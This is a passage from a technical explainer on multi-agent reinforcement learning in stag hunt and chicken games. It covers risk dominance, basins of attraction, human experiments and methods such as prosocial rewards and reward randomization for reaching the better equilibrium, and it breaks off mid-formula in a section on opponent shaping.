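In practice the odds can be worse. A neural network with small initial weights gives both actions about the same probability, so the learners start near p = q = ½ and move towards whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant. They do so because the risk-dominant action is the best reply to a partner who plays each action half the time, which is roughly how each agent's partner behaves at the start of training.

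The exact border between the basins depends on the learning rule. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary biology, an action's probability grows in proportion to its current value and its payoff advantage, so change slows near 0 and 1. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in games like this one, every interior starting point lies in one of the two basins, except those on the border, which consists of the mixed equilibrium and the paths leading into it. At S = −10 the border is curved, and about 2% of starting points lead to stag, slightly more than with plain gradients.

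If all players come from one population, or an agent trains against a copy of itself, only one probability of playing stag needs to be tracked, and stag's basin consists of all starting values above q*. *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium* derives this threshold for replicator dynamics, then constructs a different rule under which the efficient action's basin is much larger than the other action's. A basin's size therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs.

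One measure of the payoff lost when learners reach the worse equilibrium is the best possible payoff divided by the average payoff over random starting points. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) gives an upper bound of 1.21 on this ratio for a family of coordination games in which the better equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction. In the stag hunt with S = −10, the gradient learners average about 1.04 out of a possible 4, a ratio of about 3.8.

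### The 2021 experiments with PPO

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, tested this with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), then one of the strongest policy gradient methods. They first proved that when hare is risk-dominant, at most 1 − q*² of random starting points lead to stag. The true share is smaller, because this bound counts every start in which at least one agent plays stag with probability above q*, and many of those starts still end in hare.

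They then trained pairs of agents with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and four values of S, running each game ten times. The agents rarely reached stag, and did so less often as S fell. The table compares their bound with the exact share for gradient learners, calculated from the formula above.

| S | q* | Upper bound on stag | Exact share for gradient learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
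| −50 | 98% | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 99% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

The experiment's results are in the direction the calculation predicts, but ten runs are too few to measure probabilities this small. The game also differed somewhat from the one in the theorem. PPO agents played ten rounds per episode and saw both players' previous actions, so they could have learned to reciprocate, which a policy with a single probability cannot do.

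Tang and colleagues wrote that finding stag takes an exponentially large number of exploration steps. For a single payoff table, the expected number of fresh starts grows more slowly, with roughly the square of the loss from hunting alone. It rises from 72 at S = −10 to about 5,200 at S = −100. Running that many starts takes a lot of computation but is feasible in a small game. It is much less feasible when each start means training a large network.

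They found the same failure in three larger environments. One was a grid game much like the one Yasir and colleagues later used, with a monster in place of the stag. In another, called Escalation, two agents each earn 1 whenever they step onto a lit square together. If one leaves, the other loses 0.9 times the number of steps they have taken together. Ignoring later rewards, the q* for staying is 47% after one step and 90% after ten, so an agent needs more and more confidence that its partner will stay in order to keep cooperating.

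The third was a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround prey together, but the larger one can also eat its partner. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients first learned to hunt and sometimes did so side by side. Then one would eat the other by accident and collect a large reward. Further training made both more aggressive, until they kept apart and hunted alone. In a variant with no penalty for being eaten, these agents averaged a reward of 3.3 per episode and almost never hunted together. Tang and colleagues found a better equilibrium, with an average reward of 8.9, by training on randomly altered rewards, a method covered in the next section.

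### Why occasional mistakes favour hare

The gradient learners above never act at random once they have settled. If agents keep making occasional mistakes, a group can leave one equilibrium and move to the other, and over a long enough period its starting point stops affecting which equilibrium it plays.

In a population of 20 agents playing the game with S = −10, one agent occasionally reconsiders and picks the better reply to the current mix, but 1% of the time it picks the other action by mistake. Hunting is the better reply when more than 11/12 of the population hunts, which means at least 19 of the 20. If everyone is hunting, two mistakes in quick succession reduce the number of hunters to 18, and the rest then switch to foraging. If everyone is foraging, it takes 19 mistakes to make hunting the better reply. Ignoring the number of ways the mistakes can occur, the chance is about 1 in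 10⁴ for the switch to foraging and 1 in 10³⁸ for the switch to hunting, so the population spends nearly all its time foraging.

An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as the error rate does. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob showed in 1993 that a process of this kind selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, and H. Peyton Young published a similar result the same year. According to *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), the main justification for risk dominance in two-by-two games is that it should pick out the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, which random disturbances are less likely to upset.

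These results are about the very long run, which may be much longer than any training run. In a population of 1,000 with q* at 55%, hare is risk-dominant, but it takes about 450 mistakes to move the population from stag to hare. A population that starts out hunting stag would in practice keep doing so. Training procedures also often reduce exploration to nearly zero, after which agents tend to stay wherever they first settled. For most trained agents, the basin of attraction is probably a better guide to which equilibrium they reach.

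Selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium also depends on agents caring only about average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average of an uncertain payoff X with (1/β) log E[e^(βX)], where E stands for the average. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs (risk-seeking) and a negative β gives more weight to low ones (risk-averse). The threshold becomes

q* = (e^(βP) − e^(βS)) / ((e^(βR) − e^(βT)) + (e^(βP) − e^(βS)))

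With β = 1, q* falls from 92% to 7% in the game with S = −10. With β = −1, q* rises from 50% to 95% in the game with S = 0. Sufficiently risk-seeking populations provably select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while sufficiently risk-averse ones select the equilibrium whose action has the best worst case, which in the stag hunt is foraging. Both results hold whether all mistakes are equally likely or costly mistakes are rarer.

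### From one table to a Markov game

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) extends stochastic stability to games with several states and stages. In their algorithm, a critic estimates Q(s, a) for each agent, the total reward it can expect after joint action a in state s. An actor then treats the estimates for each state as a payoff table and applies a learning rule already analysed for one-shot games. Working back from the last stage, they prove that the policies that survive as mistakes become rare are those the rule would select in each of these tables.

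One of the rules they use is log-linear learning. At each update, one randomly chosen agent chooses again, picking each action with probability proportional to ε^(−r), where r is what the action would earn against the others' current actions and ε is a number between 0 and 1. When ε is small, the agent is almost certain to choose the best reply. To use this rule in a game defined by a payoff table, an agent has to know what each of its actions would have earned, including those it did not take.

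The stag hunt is a potential game, meaning that when either player switches actions, a single function φ changes by as much as that player's payoff. One such φ is R − T for joint hunting, P − S for joint foraging and 0 for a mismatch. In the long run, log-linear learning visits each outcome with probability proportional to ε^(−φ). With ε = ½ and S = −10, the weights are 2 for joint hunting, 2,048 for joint foraging and 1 for each mismatch, so the agents hunt together 0.1% of the time. With S = 0, joint hunting and joint foraging both have weight 2. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) notes that the potential in two-by-two coordination games is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium, so log-linear learning selects it as ε goes to zero.

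The alternative is a rule by Jason Marden and co-authors in which every agent has a mood, content or discontent. A discontent agent picks an action at random. A content agent repeats its last action, but with a very small probability it tries another. If nobody's action has changed, a content agent stays content. In all other cases, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1−r), where r is its latest payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.

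This rule favours outcomes with a high total payoff because agents seldom become content at other outcomes. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the payoffs are scaled so that joint hunting gives 1 and joint foraging 0.25. If two discontent agents happen to hunt together, both become content at once. If they forage together, each becomes content with a probability of about 3%, and both do with a probability of about 0.1%. In a single payoff table, an agent needs to know only its own payoff and whether anyone's action has changed.

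Zhang and colleagues compared log-linear learning with the mood-based rule in a two-stage stag hunt, running each rule 100 times for 10,000 updates. Two players who both choose stag at both stages earn 3.75 each, while two who choose hare earn 1 each from the catch. Stag is the better equilibrium, but hare is risk-dominant. Play concentrated on hare under log-linear learning and on stag under the mood-based rule, as the theory predicts.

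In the Markov version, the critic has to observe every agent's actions and store a value for every joint action in every state, whichever rule the actor uses. Two agents with two actions each need four values per state, but ten agents with ten actions each would need ten billion. Ordinary independent learners need far less information, but there is no guarantee of which equilibrium they will reach. Zhang and colleagues don't say how fast their method converges, and acknowledge that the version that learns from samples is too inefficient for practical use.

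The mood-based rule also maximises the agents' total reward, even when the outcome is not an equilibrium, if their payoffs depend on one another's actions in a suitable way. In the kettle market with prices of 20 and 19, it would select 20 for both shops. A designer who wants agents to hunt together but not collude therefore cannot use it in every game.

### What people do

Risk dominance is a much less reliable guide to what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, who could not communicate and did not keep a fixed partner. By the eighth round, most people hunted stag in the two games where it was risk-dominant. In the games where it was not, the share who hunted stag ranged from 0% to 90%, and it reached 100% in some individual sessions.

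Few of the earlier games had a q* below ½, so they ran a new experiment with 16 games. R was 90 and P was 60 in all of them, while T and S varied. In the main treatment, 70 students played all 16 games in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. The table gives the share who hunted in the last round, with q* in brackets.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 85** | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |
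| **T = 65** | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| **T = 45** | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
| **T = 25** | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |

Stag is risk-dominant in the game with T = 45 and S = 20, yet only 40% of the students hunted stag. In the game with T = 85 and S = 40, where hare is clearly risk-dominant, 50% did. Hunting rates also differed widely between sessions of the same game. With T = 25 and S = 10, hunting rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Still, people generally hunted more when q* was lower, which means the basin of stag, 1 − q*, was larger. Dal Bó and colleagues find that in this experiment the size of the basin mattered mainly in games where stag was risk-dominant.

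Whether participants also played other games made a large difference too. When other participants played only the game with T = 65 and S = 20, hunting became more common with experience and reached high levels, compared with 20% when it was one of 16 games. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results. Behaviour was much the same in a separate treatment where points were chances of winning a fixed prize, which should make people risk-neutral over points.

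The measure also applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is treated as a choice between GRIM and always defecting. Dal Bó and colleagues cite an analysis of fifteen articles which found that, once GRIM was risk-dominant, people cooperated more as its basin grew. But the measure can be badly misleading for learning agents. In the version of the game that Foerster and colleagues used, GRIM is the better choice if the partner is more than about 4% likely to play it, yet independent learners almost always defected. The calculation is based on a choice between two complete strategies, whereas the learners had to discover a reciprocal one by adjusting five probabilities.

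People also respond to the gap between the stag and hare payoffs, which gradient learners ignore. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) discusses two games with the same q*, about 54%, but different payoff gaps. In the game with the larger gap, 81% of participants hunted stag in the first round and 88% did by round 75. In the other game, the share fell from 64% to 50%. R − T is 11 and P − S is 13 in both games, so an independent learner's slope is 24q − 13 in each. Two such learners with the same starting point would reach the same equilibrium in both games, regardless of the payoff gap.

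## Changing the learner to reach the better stag hunt outcome

In the game with S = −10, two gradient learners reach joint hunting from only 1 in 72 starting points, and PPO agents rarely reached it either. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tried to make joint hunting more likely by changing the agents' rewards, the payoffs they trained on, their available actions or the data they learned from. Two 2026 papers on risk aversion differ on whether it helps. All these methods still let agents forage, whereas the shields discussed later can forbid it.

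### Rewarding an agent for its partner's payoff

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained agents on a weighted average of both players' payoffs. An agent's own payoff has weight 1 − α and its partner's has weight α, so an agent with α = 0 is selfish and one with α = ½ counts both payoffs equally.

The new weights matter only when the two players choose differently. A lone hunter now gets (1 − α)S + αT, and a lone forager gets (1 − α)T + αS. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting is better when

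qR + (1 − q)[(1 − α)S + αT] > q[(1 − α)T + αS] + (1 − q)P

Solving for q gives the new threshold:

q* = ((P − S) − α(T − S)) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

To choose hunting, a prosocial agent needs less confidence that its partner will hunt than a selfish agent does, because raising α lowers the numerator of q* and leaves the denominator unchanged. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −10, q* falls from 92% at α = 0 to 37.5% at α = ½. At α = ½, q* is below 50% in every stag hunt, because R is greater than P.

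If α reaches (P − S)/(T − S), the threshold is zero and the agent does best to hunt whatever its partner does. A selfish partner then learns to hunt too as the agent hunts more often, so one prosocial agent is enough to get both hunting. The required α is only ⅓ when S = 0, but 11/13, or about 85%, when S = −10. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly used weights of ½ or less, because an agent with a higher weight may accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

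When the weights are too low to make hunting always the best choice, the outcome still depends on where the agents start. Two gradient learners end up hunting if the sum of their hunting probabilities starts above the sum of their thresholds. The table gives the results for S = −10.

| Agents with α = ½ | Sum of thresholds | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.83 | 1.4% |
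| One | 1.29 | 25% |
| Both | 0.75 | 72% |

In the paper's own experiments with a payoff table (R = 2, T = P = 1 and several values of S), one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. The larger gap in the table above suggests the result depends on the payoffs and how the agents are initialised.

A single agent has less influence in a larger group. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the stag hunt with their neighbours on a network. On a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, but when all five were connected to one another, making one agent prosocial made little difference. They also tried a game in which five players choose how much effort to put into a project and the lowest effort determines its success. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. This makes sense because a player already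 working harder than someone else helps nobody by doing more.

They also trained agents in grid games. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature one gives 2 points to both players, so the agents do best if both wait. Making one agent prosocial helped, because its partner then came across mature plants and easily learned to wait too. In a grid version of the stag hunt, making one agent prosocial helped very little. The stag chases the nearest agent, which usually steps on it alone during early exploration and is gored, and even a prosocial agent learns to avoid that. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to save its partner from being gored. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt, because they were unlikely to step on it at the same moment, and no weighting of payoffs helps an agent that has never experienced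 a joint catch. Yasir and colleagues' agents later had a similar problem with a wandering stag.

Prosocial rewards have drawbacks too. A prosocial agent can be exploited in a prisoner's dilemma, and it loses by hunting if its partner isn't learning. Such rewards would also give the two kettle shops a reason to keep their prices high.

### Training on other payoffs first

Tang and colleagues kept the agents mostly selfish but changed the payoffs they trained on. Their method, reward randomization, draws random reward functions and trains a new pair of agents on each. The researcher then tests every pair in the real game and fine-tunes the best one by training it further on the real rewards.

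This works because the number of runs needed does not depend on how much a lone hunter loses in the real game. Suppose all four payoffs in a table are random numbers between −1 and 1. In a quarter of such tables, hunting is better whatever the partner does, so gradient learners always end up hunting. In another quarter, matching the partner is best, and on average half the starting points lead to joint hunting. Each run therefore reaches joint hunting with probability 3/8, and at least one of ten runs reaches it more than 99% of the time. Ten fresh starts on the real payoffs with S = −10 would reach it only about 13% of the time. Tang and colleagues prove a slightly higher success rate for randomized payoffs, at least 0.4 per run.

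In a simple stag hunt, fine-tuning on the real rewards changes little, because a pair that has learned to hunt almost all the time will keep hunting under those rewards. Fine-tuning matters more in larger games, where the best policy for the altered rewards may do poorly on the real ones. In Tang and colleagues' grid game with a monster, the reward was a weighted sum of three events: catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. The real weights were 5, 2 and −2, and the training weights were random. When only the joint catch counted, the agents learned to stand on one square together and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning, they learned to meet first and then walk towards it together. Agents trained with the full method earned more than agents trained on shared rewards or with several methods designed to improve exploration.

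In two-player Agar.io, Tang and colleagues varied the reward for eating one's partner and how much the agents shared rewards. In the variant with no penalty for being eaten, fine-tuning accounted for about half of the improvement over ordinary training, raising the best pair's average from 6.0 to 8.9. With the penalty, fine-tuning raised that average only from 3.8 to 4.3. Full reward sharing went wrong in the variant without the penalty, where the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner until the larger one ate it.

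The discarded pairs can also help train an agent that doesn't have to commit to hunting or foraging before it meets its partner. Tang and colleagues trained a new agent against a mixture of cooperative and aggressive Agar.io players, then tested it with players it had not met, switching the partner's type halfway through each episode. When the partner switched from aggressive to cooperative, the agent's average reward in the second half was 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a cooperation specialist and 1.1 for a competition specialist. After the opposite switch, the agent averaged 0.7, the cooperation specialist −0.2 and the competition specialist 0.8.

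Reward randomization requires the designer to control both agents during training and to know which events to put in the reward. It suits a company training its own fleet of robots better than one whose robots will learn alongside a competitor's.

### Letting agents give reward away

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues objected that prosocial rewards require somebody with the power to make agents care about one another. They instead left the agents selfish but let them transfer reward. Besides hunting or foraging, an agent could give its partner a fixed amount of its own reward.

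In a one-shot game, a selfish agent always does better by taking the same action without giving a gift. The pure equilibria therefore stay the same, and agents that settle on one of them stop giving. Wang and colleagues still found that the option to give gifts increased the share of starting points that led to joint hunting, and they report more joint hunting among agents trained with deep Q-networks. They suggest that gifts early in training make hunting less risky for the partner.

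This explanation doesn't fit the one-shot game, because the partner receives the gift whichever action it takes. A gift of 10 raises the values of hunting and foraging by 10 each, so the difference between them stays the same. The giver's loss is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues' agents raise an action's score in proportion to its current probability multiplied by its advantage over the agent's average payoff. Giving lowers that average so much that hunting and foraging without a gift both have payoffs well above it, and whichever of the two is already more probable gains faster.

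In their game with R = 2, T = P = 1 and S = −6, q* is 87.5%, so without gifts, two agents that each hunt 80% of the time end up foraging. If each agent instead hunts without giving 40% of the time, forages without giving 10% of the time, and splits the rest equally between hunting with a gift of 10 and foraging with a gift of 10, hunting is still four times as common as foraging among the actions without a gift. Following the gradient, both agents quickly stop giving, and by then each hunts more than 87.5% of the time, so they end up hunting. The gifts strengthened their existing tendency to hunt. Gifts also strengthen a tendency to forage, but in a game this risky most agents with that tendency would have foraged anyway.

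In a repeated game, an agent can make a gift depend on what its partner did, so giving could reduce the risk of hunting in the way Wang and colleagues describe. Conditional gifts can also create new equilibria in which an agent cooperates only if it is paid. Wang and colleagues focused on the one-shot case and gave only preliminary results for repeated games.

### Learning a convention from observed play

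Sometimes a new agent has to fit in with a group that has already settled on an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give the example of self-driving cars that train together in simulation. The cars may learn to avoid one another perfectly but still drive on the wrong side of the road for the country where they are deployed.

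One method trains simulated copies of all the players but adds a small sample of real behaviour, recorded as pairs of a state and the action taken there. Each agent uses gradient ascent to maximise its reward plus λ times the log-probability its policy gives to the recorded actions. The sample is too small for imitation alone to produce a good policy, but it only has to indicate which equilibrium the group is playing. The agent can learn the rest of the policy by training on rewards.

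A few recorded hunts can be enough to bring a pair of agents to joint hunting in a one-state stag hunt. With S = −10 and both agents hunting half the time, each has a slope of −5 and would normally drift towards foraging. Each recorded hunt adds λ/p to an agent's slope, where p is the agent's probability of hunting, so it adds 2 when λ = 1 and p = ½. Two recorded hunts for each player raise the slope only to −1. Three raise it to +1 and are enough for the pair to reach joint hunting from any starting point. The designer can then reduce λ to zero, and the pair will keep hunting because joint hunting is an equilibrium.

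If the sample keeps its influence permanently, it can create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe five agents who each earn a point for every other agent that picks the same letter. If one of them is forced to choose A, the other four can settle on B. They recommend reducing λ over time, although a fixed value caused no visible problems in their experiments.

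They tested the method in a traffic game, a communication task and a grid stag hunt. In the traffic game, ten agents had to reach their goals without colliding, and separate training runs produced incompatible rules about which side to drive on. With a few observations, new agents learned the group's side and did almost as well as agents trained with the group, while agents trained only to imitate did not. In the stag hunt, agents using the method could learn a hunting convention that ordinary training rarely reaches.

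The method helps with joint hunting only if another player is already hunting. An agent that joined a group of foragers would learn to forage. The method also has no safeguard against harmful conventions, so a pricing agent that observed firms charging high prices could learn to charge them too.

### Risk aversion and unreliable partners

None of these four methods gives an agent a reason to be cautious with a partner that might fail. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, made their agents risk-averse for that purpose. At each step, their algorithm estimates a payoff table for the current state and solves it for an equilibrium in which agents usually, but not always, choose the better action. A risk-averse agent also gives extra weight to partner behaviour that would leave it worse off. The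 algorithm solves for both agents together, so they are not independent learners.

The stag hunt in their experiments is a modified Melting Pot environment on a 9-by-9 grid. Hares are near where agents start, and stags are in the corners. Each agent carries one resource at a time. As in the original environment, agents receive 4 each for hunting a stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting a stag alone.

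Gonzales and colleagues call joint foraging the risk-dominant outcome, but with these payoffs q* is 2/(2 + 2), or ½, so neither outcome is strictly risk-dominant. Risk aversion tips the balance towards foraging. Under the exponential formula that Mohammadi and colleagues used, a β of −1 raises q* to 88%. The grid may also favour hares, since they take fewer steps to reach.

After 5,000 training episodes, the least risk-averse pairs hunted stag and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned about 20. In these experiments, a low value of the parameter τ corresponds to strong risk aversion, although the paper's definition of τ implies the opposite. The reward for joint hunting is only twice that for joint foraging, so the threefold gap in returns suggests that the most risk-averse pairs also completed fewer exchanges or had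 more mismatches.

The paper describes three kinds of test. The first is self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. In the second, the partner takes a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, with probability δ at each step and otherwise follows its trained policy. The third pairs agents that trained separately under different algorithms, but Gonzales and colleagues report those results only for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together.

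In the stag hunt, the strongly risk-averse agents kept most of their return as δ rose, while the agents that had learned to hunt stag lost much of theirs. The payoffs make this almost inevitable, because an agent holding a hare gets 2 whatever its partner holds. The paper's main measure, retention, also favours the cautious agents, since it divides an agent's return by what it earned with an undisturbed partner. If a partner turns up without a stag in 30% of encounters, a stag hunter averages 2.8, or 70% of its usual 4, while a hare hunter keeps 100% of its 2. The stag hunter still earns more despite its lower retention, as it would whenever its partner failed less than half the time.

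The Overcooked results are more interesting because the game has no equivalent of the hare to fall back on. When the partner's action was fixed 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents and those based on Nash equilibria kept less than 40%. Moderately risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as unfamiliar Nash-based partners. But both cooks get the same reward for each soup delivered, so this gap must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. It reflects which cook did more of those steps, and is weaker evidence that the two worked well together. All the experiments used a single training seed, so it's hard to tell how much the results would vary between runs.

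### Damping the update instead

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, agree that risk aversion pushes agents towards foraging, but they treat this as the failure to avoid. They focus mainly on agents that have learned to hunt and then stop because an exploring partner occasionally fails to hunt with them. They argue that making such an agent averse to variable returns makes it stop hunting sooner.

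Their stag hunt has T = P, so only hunting is risky. Let Δ = R − S be the gap between a successful hunt and a failed one. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting has an average payoff of S + qΔ and a standard deviation of Δ√(q(1 − q)). A risk-averse agent subtracts β times the standard deviation, so it is indifferent when

S + qΔ − βΔ√(q(1 − q)) = P

Dividing by Δ and using q* = (P − S)/Δ gives

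q − β√(q(1 − q)) = q*

For small β, the new threshold is therefore about q* + β√(q*(1 − q*)). The paper divides the second term by Δ, which does not follow from its starting equation and would mean that switching the payoffs from dollars to cents changed the threshold. The error makes the effect look too small. With payoffs of 5 for a joint hunt, 2 for foraging and −5 for a failed hunt, q* is 70%. A β of 0.1 raises the threshold to about 74%, whereas the printed formula gives 70.5%.

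Ganguly and colleagues conclude that an agent should guard against noise in its learning updates and leave its valuation of returns alone. Their algorithm, RATTL (Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning), keeps a running estimate of how often the partner hunts. Whenever the agent has hunted, the algorithm multiplies the update by

τ = 1 / (1 + βσ²)

where σ² is the estimated probability that the partner hunts times the estimated probability that it doesn't. Updates after foraging stay at full size. They claim that this lowers the threshold for hunting by βq*(1 − q*)/Δ.

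Multiplying a whole gradient by a positive number cannot move the point where it is zero. RATTL rescales only part of the gradient, so the question needs more care. Let H and F be the average payoffs from hunting and foraging, and let b be the baseline, an average of recent rewards that the agent subtracts from each new reward. For an agent that hunts with probability p, the expected change in its preference for hunting is proportional to

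p(1 − p) [ τ(H − b) − (F − b) ]

If τ multiplied both terms in the bracket, b would cancel and the agent would be indifferent at H = F, as before. With τ on the first term only, it is indifferent when

H = F + (F − b)βσ²

The threshold can therefore move only if the baseline differs from the payoff for foraging. If the baseline b is the agent's current average payoff, pH + (1 − p)F, the only solution is again H = F, so the threshold does not move.

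The threshold moves when the baseline is out of date. In the game with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and with β = 1, an agent whose recent rewards averaged 4 would keep hunting until its partner's hunting probability fell to about 66%, rather than the usual 70%. This helps an agent with a good record keep hunting through a few failures. But an agent whose recent rewards averaged 0 would need its partner to hunt with a probability of about 74%, so the same rule makes it harder to start hunting again after several failures. The claimed formula doesn't capture either effect because it leaves out the baseline.

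Damping also shrinks the update from each failed hunt, so it takes a longer unlucky run to push the agent below the threshold. A lower learning rate has a similar effect. With β = 1, the factor τ never falls below 0.8, because σ² is at most ¼. If the partner really hunts too rarely, a damped agent will still learn to forage, but more slowly.

The paper's predictions for other games have further problems. For the game with a threshold of 70%, the paper predicts that RATTL will lower the threshold to 58%, but its own formula gives 68%. A game it labels "Chicken" has payoffs of 4, 2 and −1, which make it another stag hunt.

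In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues added damping to PPO and trained it for 3,000 episodes. With β = 1, the agent settled on hunting stag. With β = −1, which enlarges the updates after hunting, it settled on hare. Ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time. They also report the "Price of Paranoia", the players' total payoff divided by what it would be if the agent always played safe. This ratio was 2.88 with β = 1, 2.51 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 with β = −1.

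The partner in this experiment followed a new random strategy at every step instead of learning, although the paper is about the noise that learning partners create. These strategies should make it hunt half the time on average. With the payoffs the paper lists for its stag hunt, hunting with such a partner earns 0 on average and foraging earns 2. If the experiment used those payoffs, the agent that always hunted had learned the wrong response.

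A second set of experiments suggests the opposite. When 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise, agents with β = 1 and β = 2 hunted only about half the time, while those with β = −1 stayed above 90%. The paper calls positive β risk-averse here but risk-seeking in the main experiment, so it's unclear whether the two sets of agents used the same rule. PPO is the only outside method in the comparison, though earlier algorithms also reduce the effect of bad outcomes on learning. Risk-neutral agents, with no damping, also hunted more than 90% of the time under the heaviest noise, so the collapse that RATTL is meant to prevent did not occur.

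## Chicken: which agent yields and when both crash

Economists call chicken an anti-coordination game because, unlike in the stag hunt, an agent does best by taking the opposite action to its partner's. Each agent wants the other to yield, so learning determines which one benefits as well as how often they crash.

Most of the examples below use these payoffs, where C is the cost of a crash.

| Chicken | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
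|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −C, −C |

If the first agent goes straight with probability x and the second with probability y, their average payoffs are

V₁ = x − y − Cxy and V₂ = y − x − Cxy

The slope of V₁ with respect to x is 1 − Cy, so an agent does better by going straight if its partner goes straight less than 1/C of the time, and by swerving if the partner goes straight more often. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent goes straight with probability 1/C, so they crash with probability 1/C². With C = 100, each goes straight 1% of the time and they crash once in 10,000 rounds on average.

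In the mixed equilibrium, a larger crash penalty C lowers both the frequency of crashes and the average loss from them. Raising C from 10 to 100 makes crashes 100 times rarer and reduces each agent's average loss from 0.1 to 0.01 per round. In the two pure equilibria, the agents never crash. Frequent crashes among learning agents therefore need another explanation, such as how the agents learn or which opponents they meet.

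### Hawks and doves

In the literature on opponent shaping, a "naive learner" is an independent learner that follows only the slope of its own payoff. When two naive learners play chicken with probabilities x and y, the slopes are 1 − Cy for the first and 1 − Cx for the second. Adding the slopes gives 2 − C(x + y), so the sum of the probabilities moves towards 2/C. Subtracting the second from the first gives C(x − y), so any gap between the agents grows. In the stag hunt, the gap shrinks and the sum moves away from its threshold.

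Suppose C is 100 and the agents start by going straight 50% and 40% of the time. Their slopes are −39 and −49, so both go straight less often at first. The second agent's probability reaches zero while the first agent's is still about 31%. The first agent's slope is then +1, so it goes straight more and more often, and the second has no reason to go straight again. A much smaller initial difference would have led to the same outcome, and the agents settle at 1/C only if their starting probabilities are exactly equal.

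*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) reports experiments in which two agents started with almost the same policy, but one learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve. Small differences in their starting parameters determined which agent swerved. Each agent received 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it received 0 and the other received 40. The two agents' average payoff was therefore 20, compared with 30 if both had swerved.

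Something similar happens when agents must also learn to move. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two deep Q-networks on a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent had to cross to the opposite edge. It got a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step. The agents started in symmetric positions, either facing each other or with paths that crossed at right angles.

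In each pair, the agent that happened to find the reward first learned to go straight to its target. Its partner learned to step aside when they faced each other and to wait when their paths crossed.

Reddi and Vinnicombe describe the result as initially surprising because they would have expected agents in a symmetric game to share the burden of avoiding each other. By their account of the payoffs, though, a detour lowers an agent's payoff by about the same amount whatever the other agent does. One detour is enough to prevent a collision, so the pair earns a higher total payoff when only one agent yields than when both do. The paper gives no crash rates or number of training runs, so it's unclear how reliably the pairs avoided each other.

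A split like this is safe only for agents that learned it together. If a company trained many pairs separately and then mixed the agents at random, half would be hawks (the ones that go straight), and a quarter of all meetings would be between two hawks. Those two would crash unless they adapted quickly.

Prosocial rewards, which helped in the stag hunt, remove the temptation to go straight if both agents have them. An agent that counts both payoffs equally has no reason to go straight while its partner swerves, because its own payoff rises by 1 and its partner's falls by 1. But if only one agent has prosocial rewards, its selfish partner can go straight every time.

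### Commitment and opponent shaping

A driver can win a game of chicken by giving up the ability to swerve. The traditional example is throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this, they get −1 by swerving and −C by going straight, so they swerve. The move fails if the other driver doesn't notice, can't react in time or has also thrown out their wheel.

In chicken, a learning agent can go straight until its partner has learned to swerve. A naive learner cannot plan this, because it calculates its gradient as if its partner's policy were fixed. Opponent shaping also accounts for how the agent's behavior affects its partner's learning. Foerster and colleagues developed the best-known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which produced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

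A naive learner with parameters θ₁ makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

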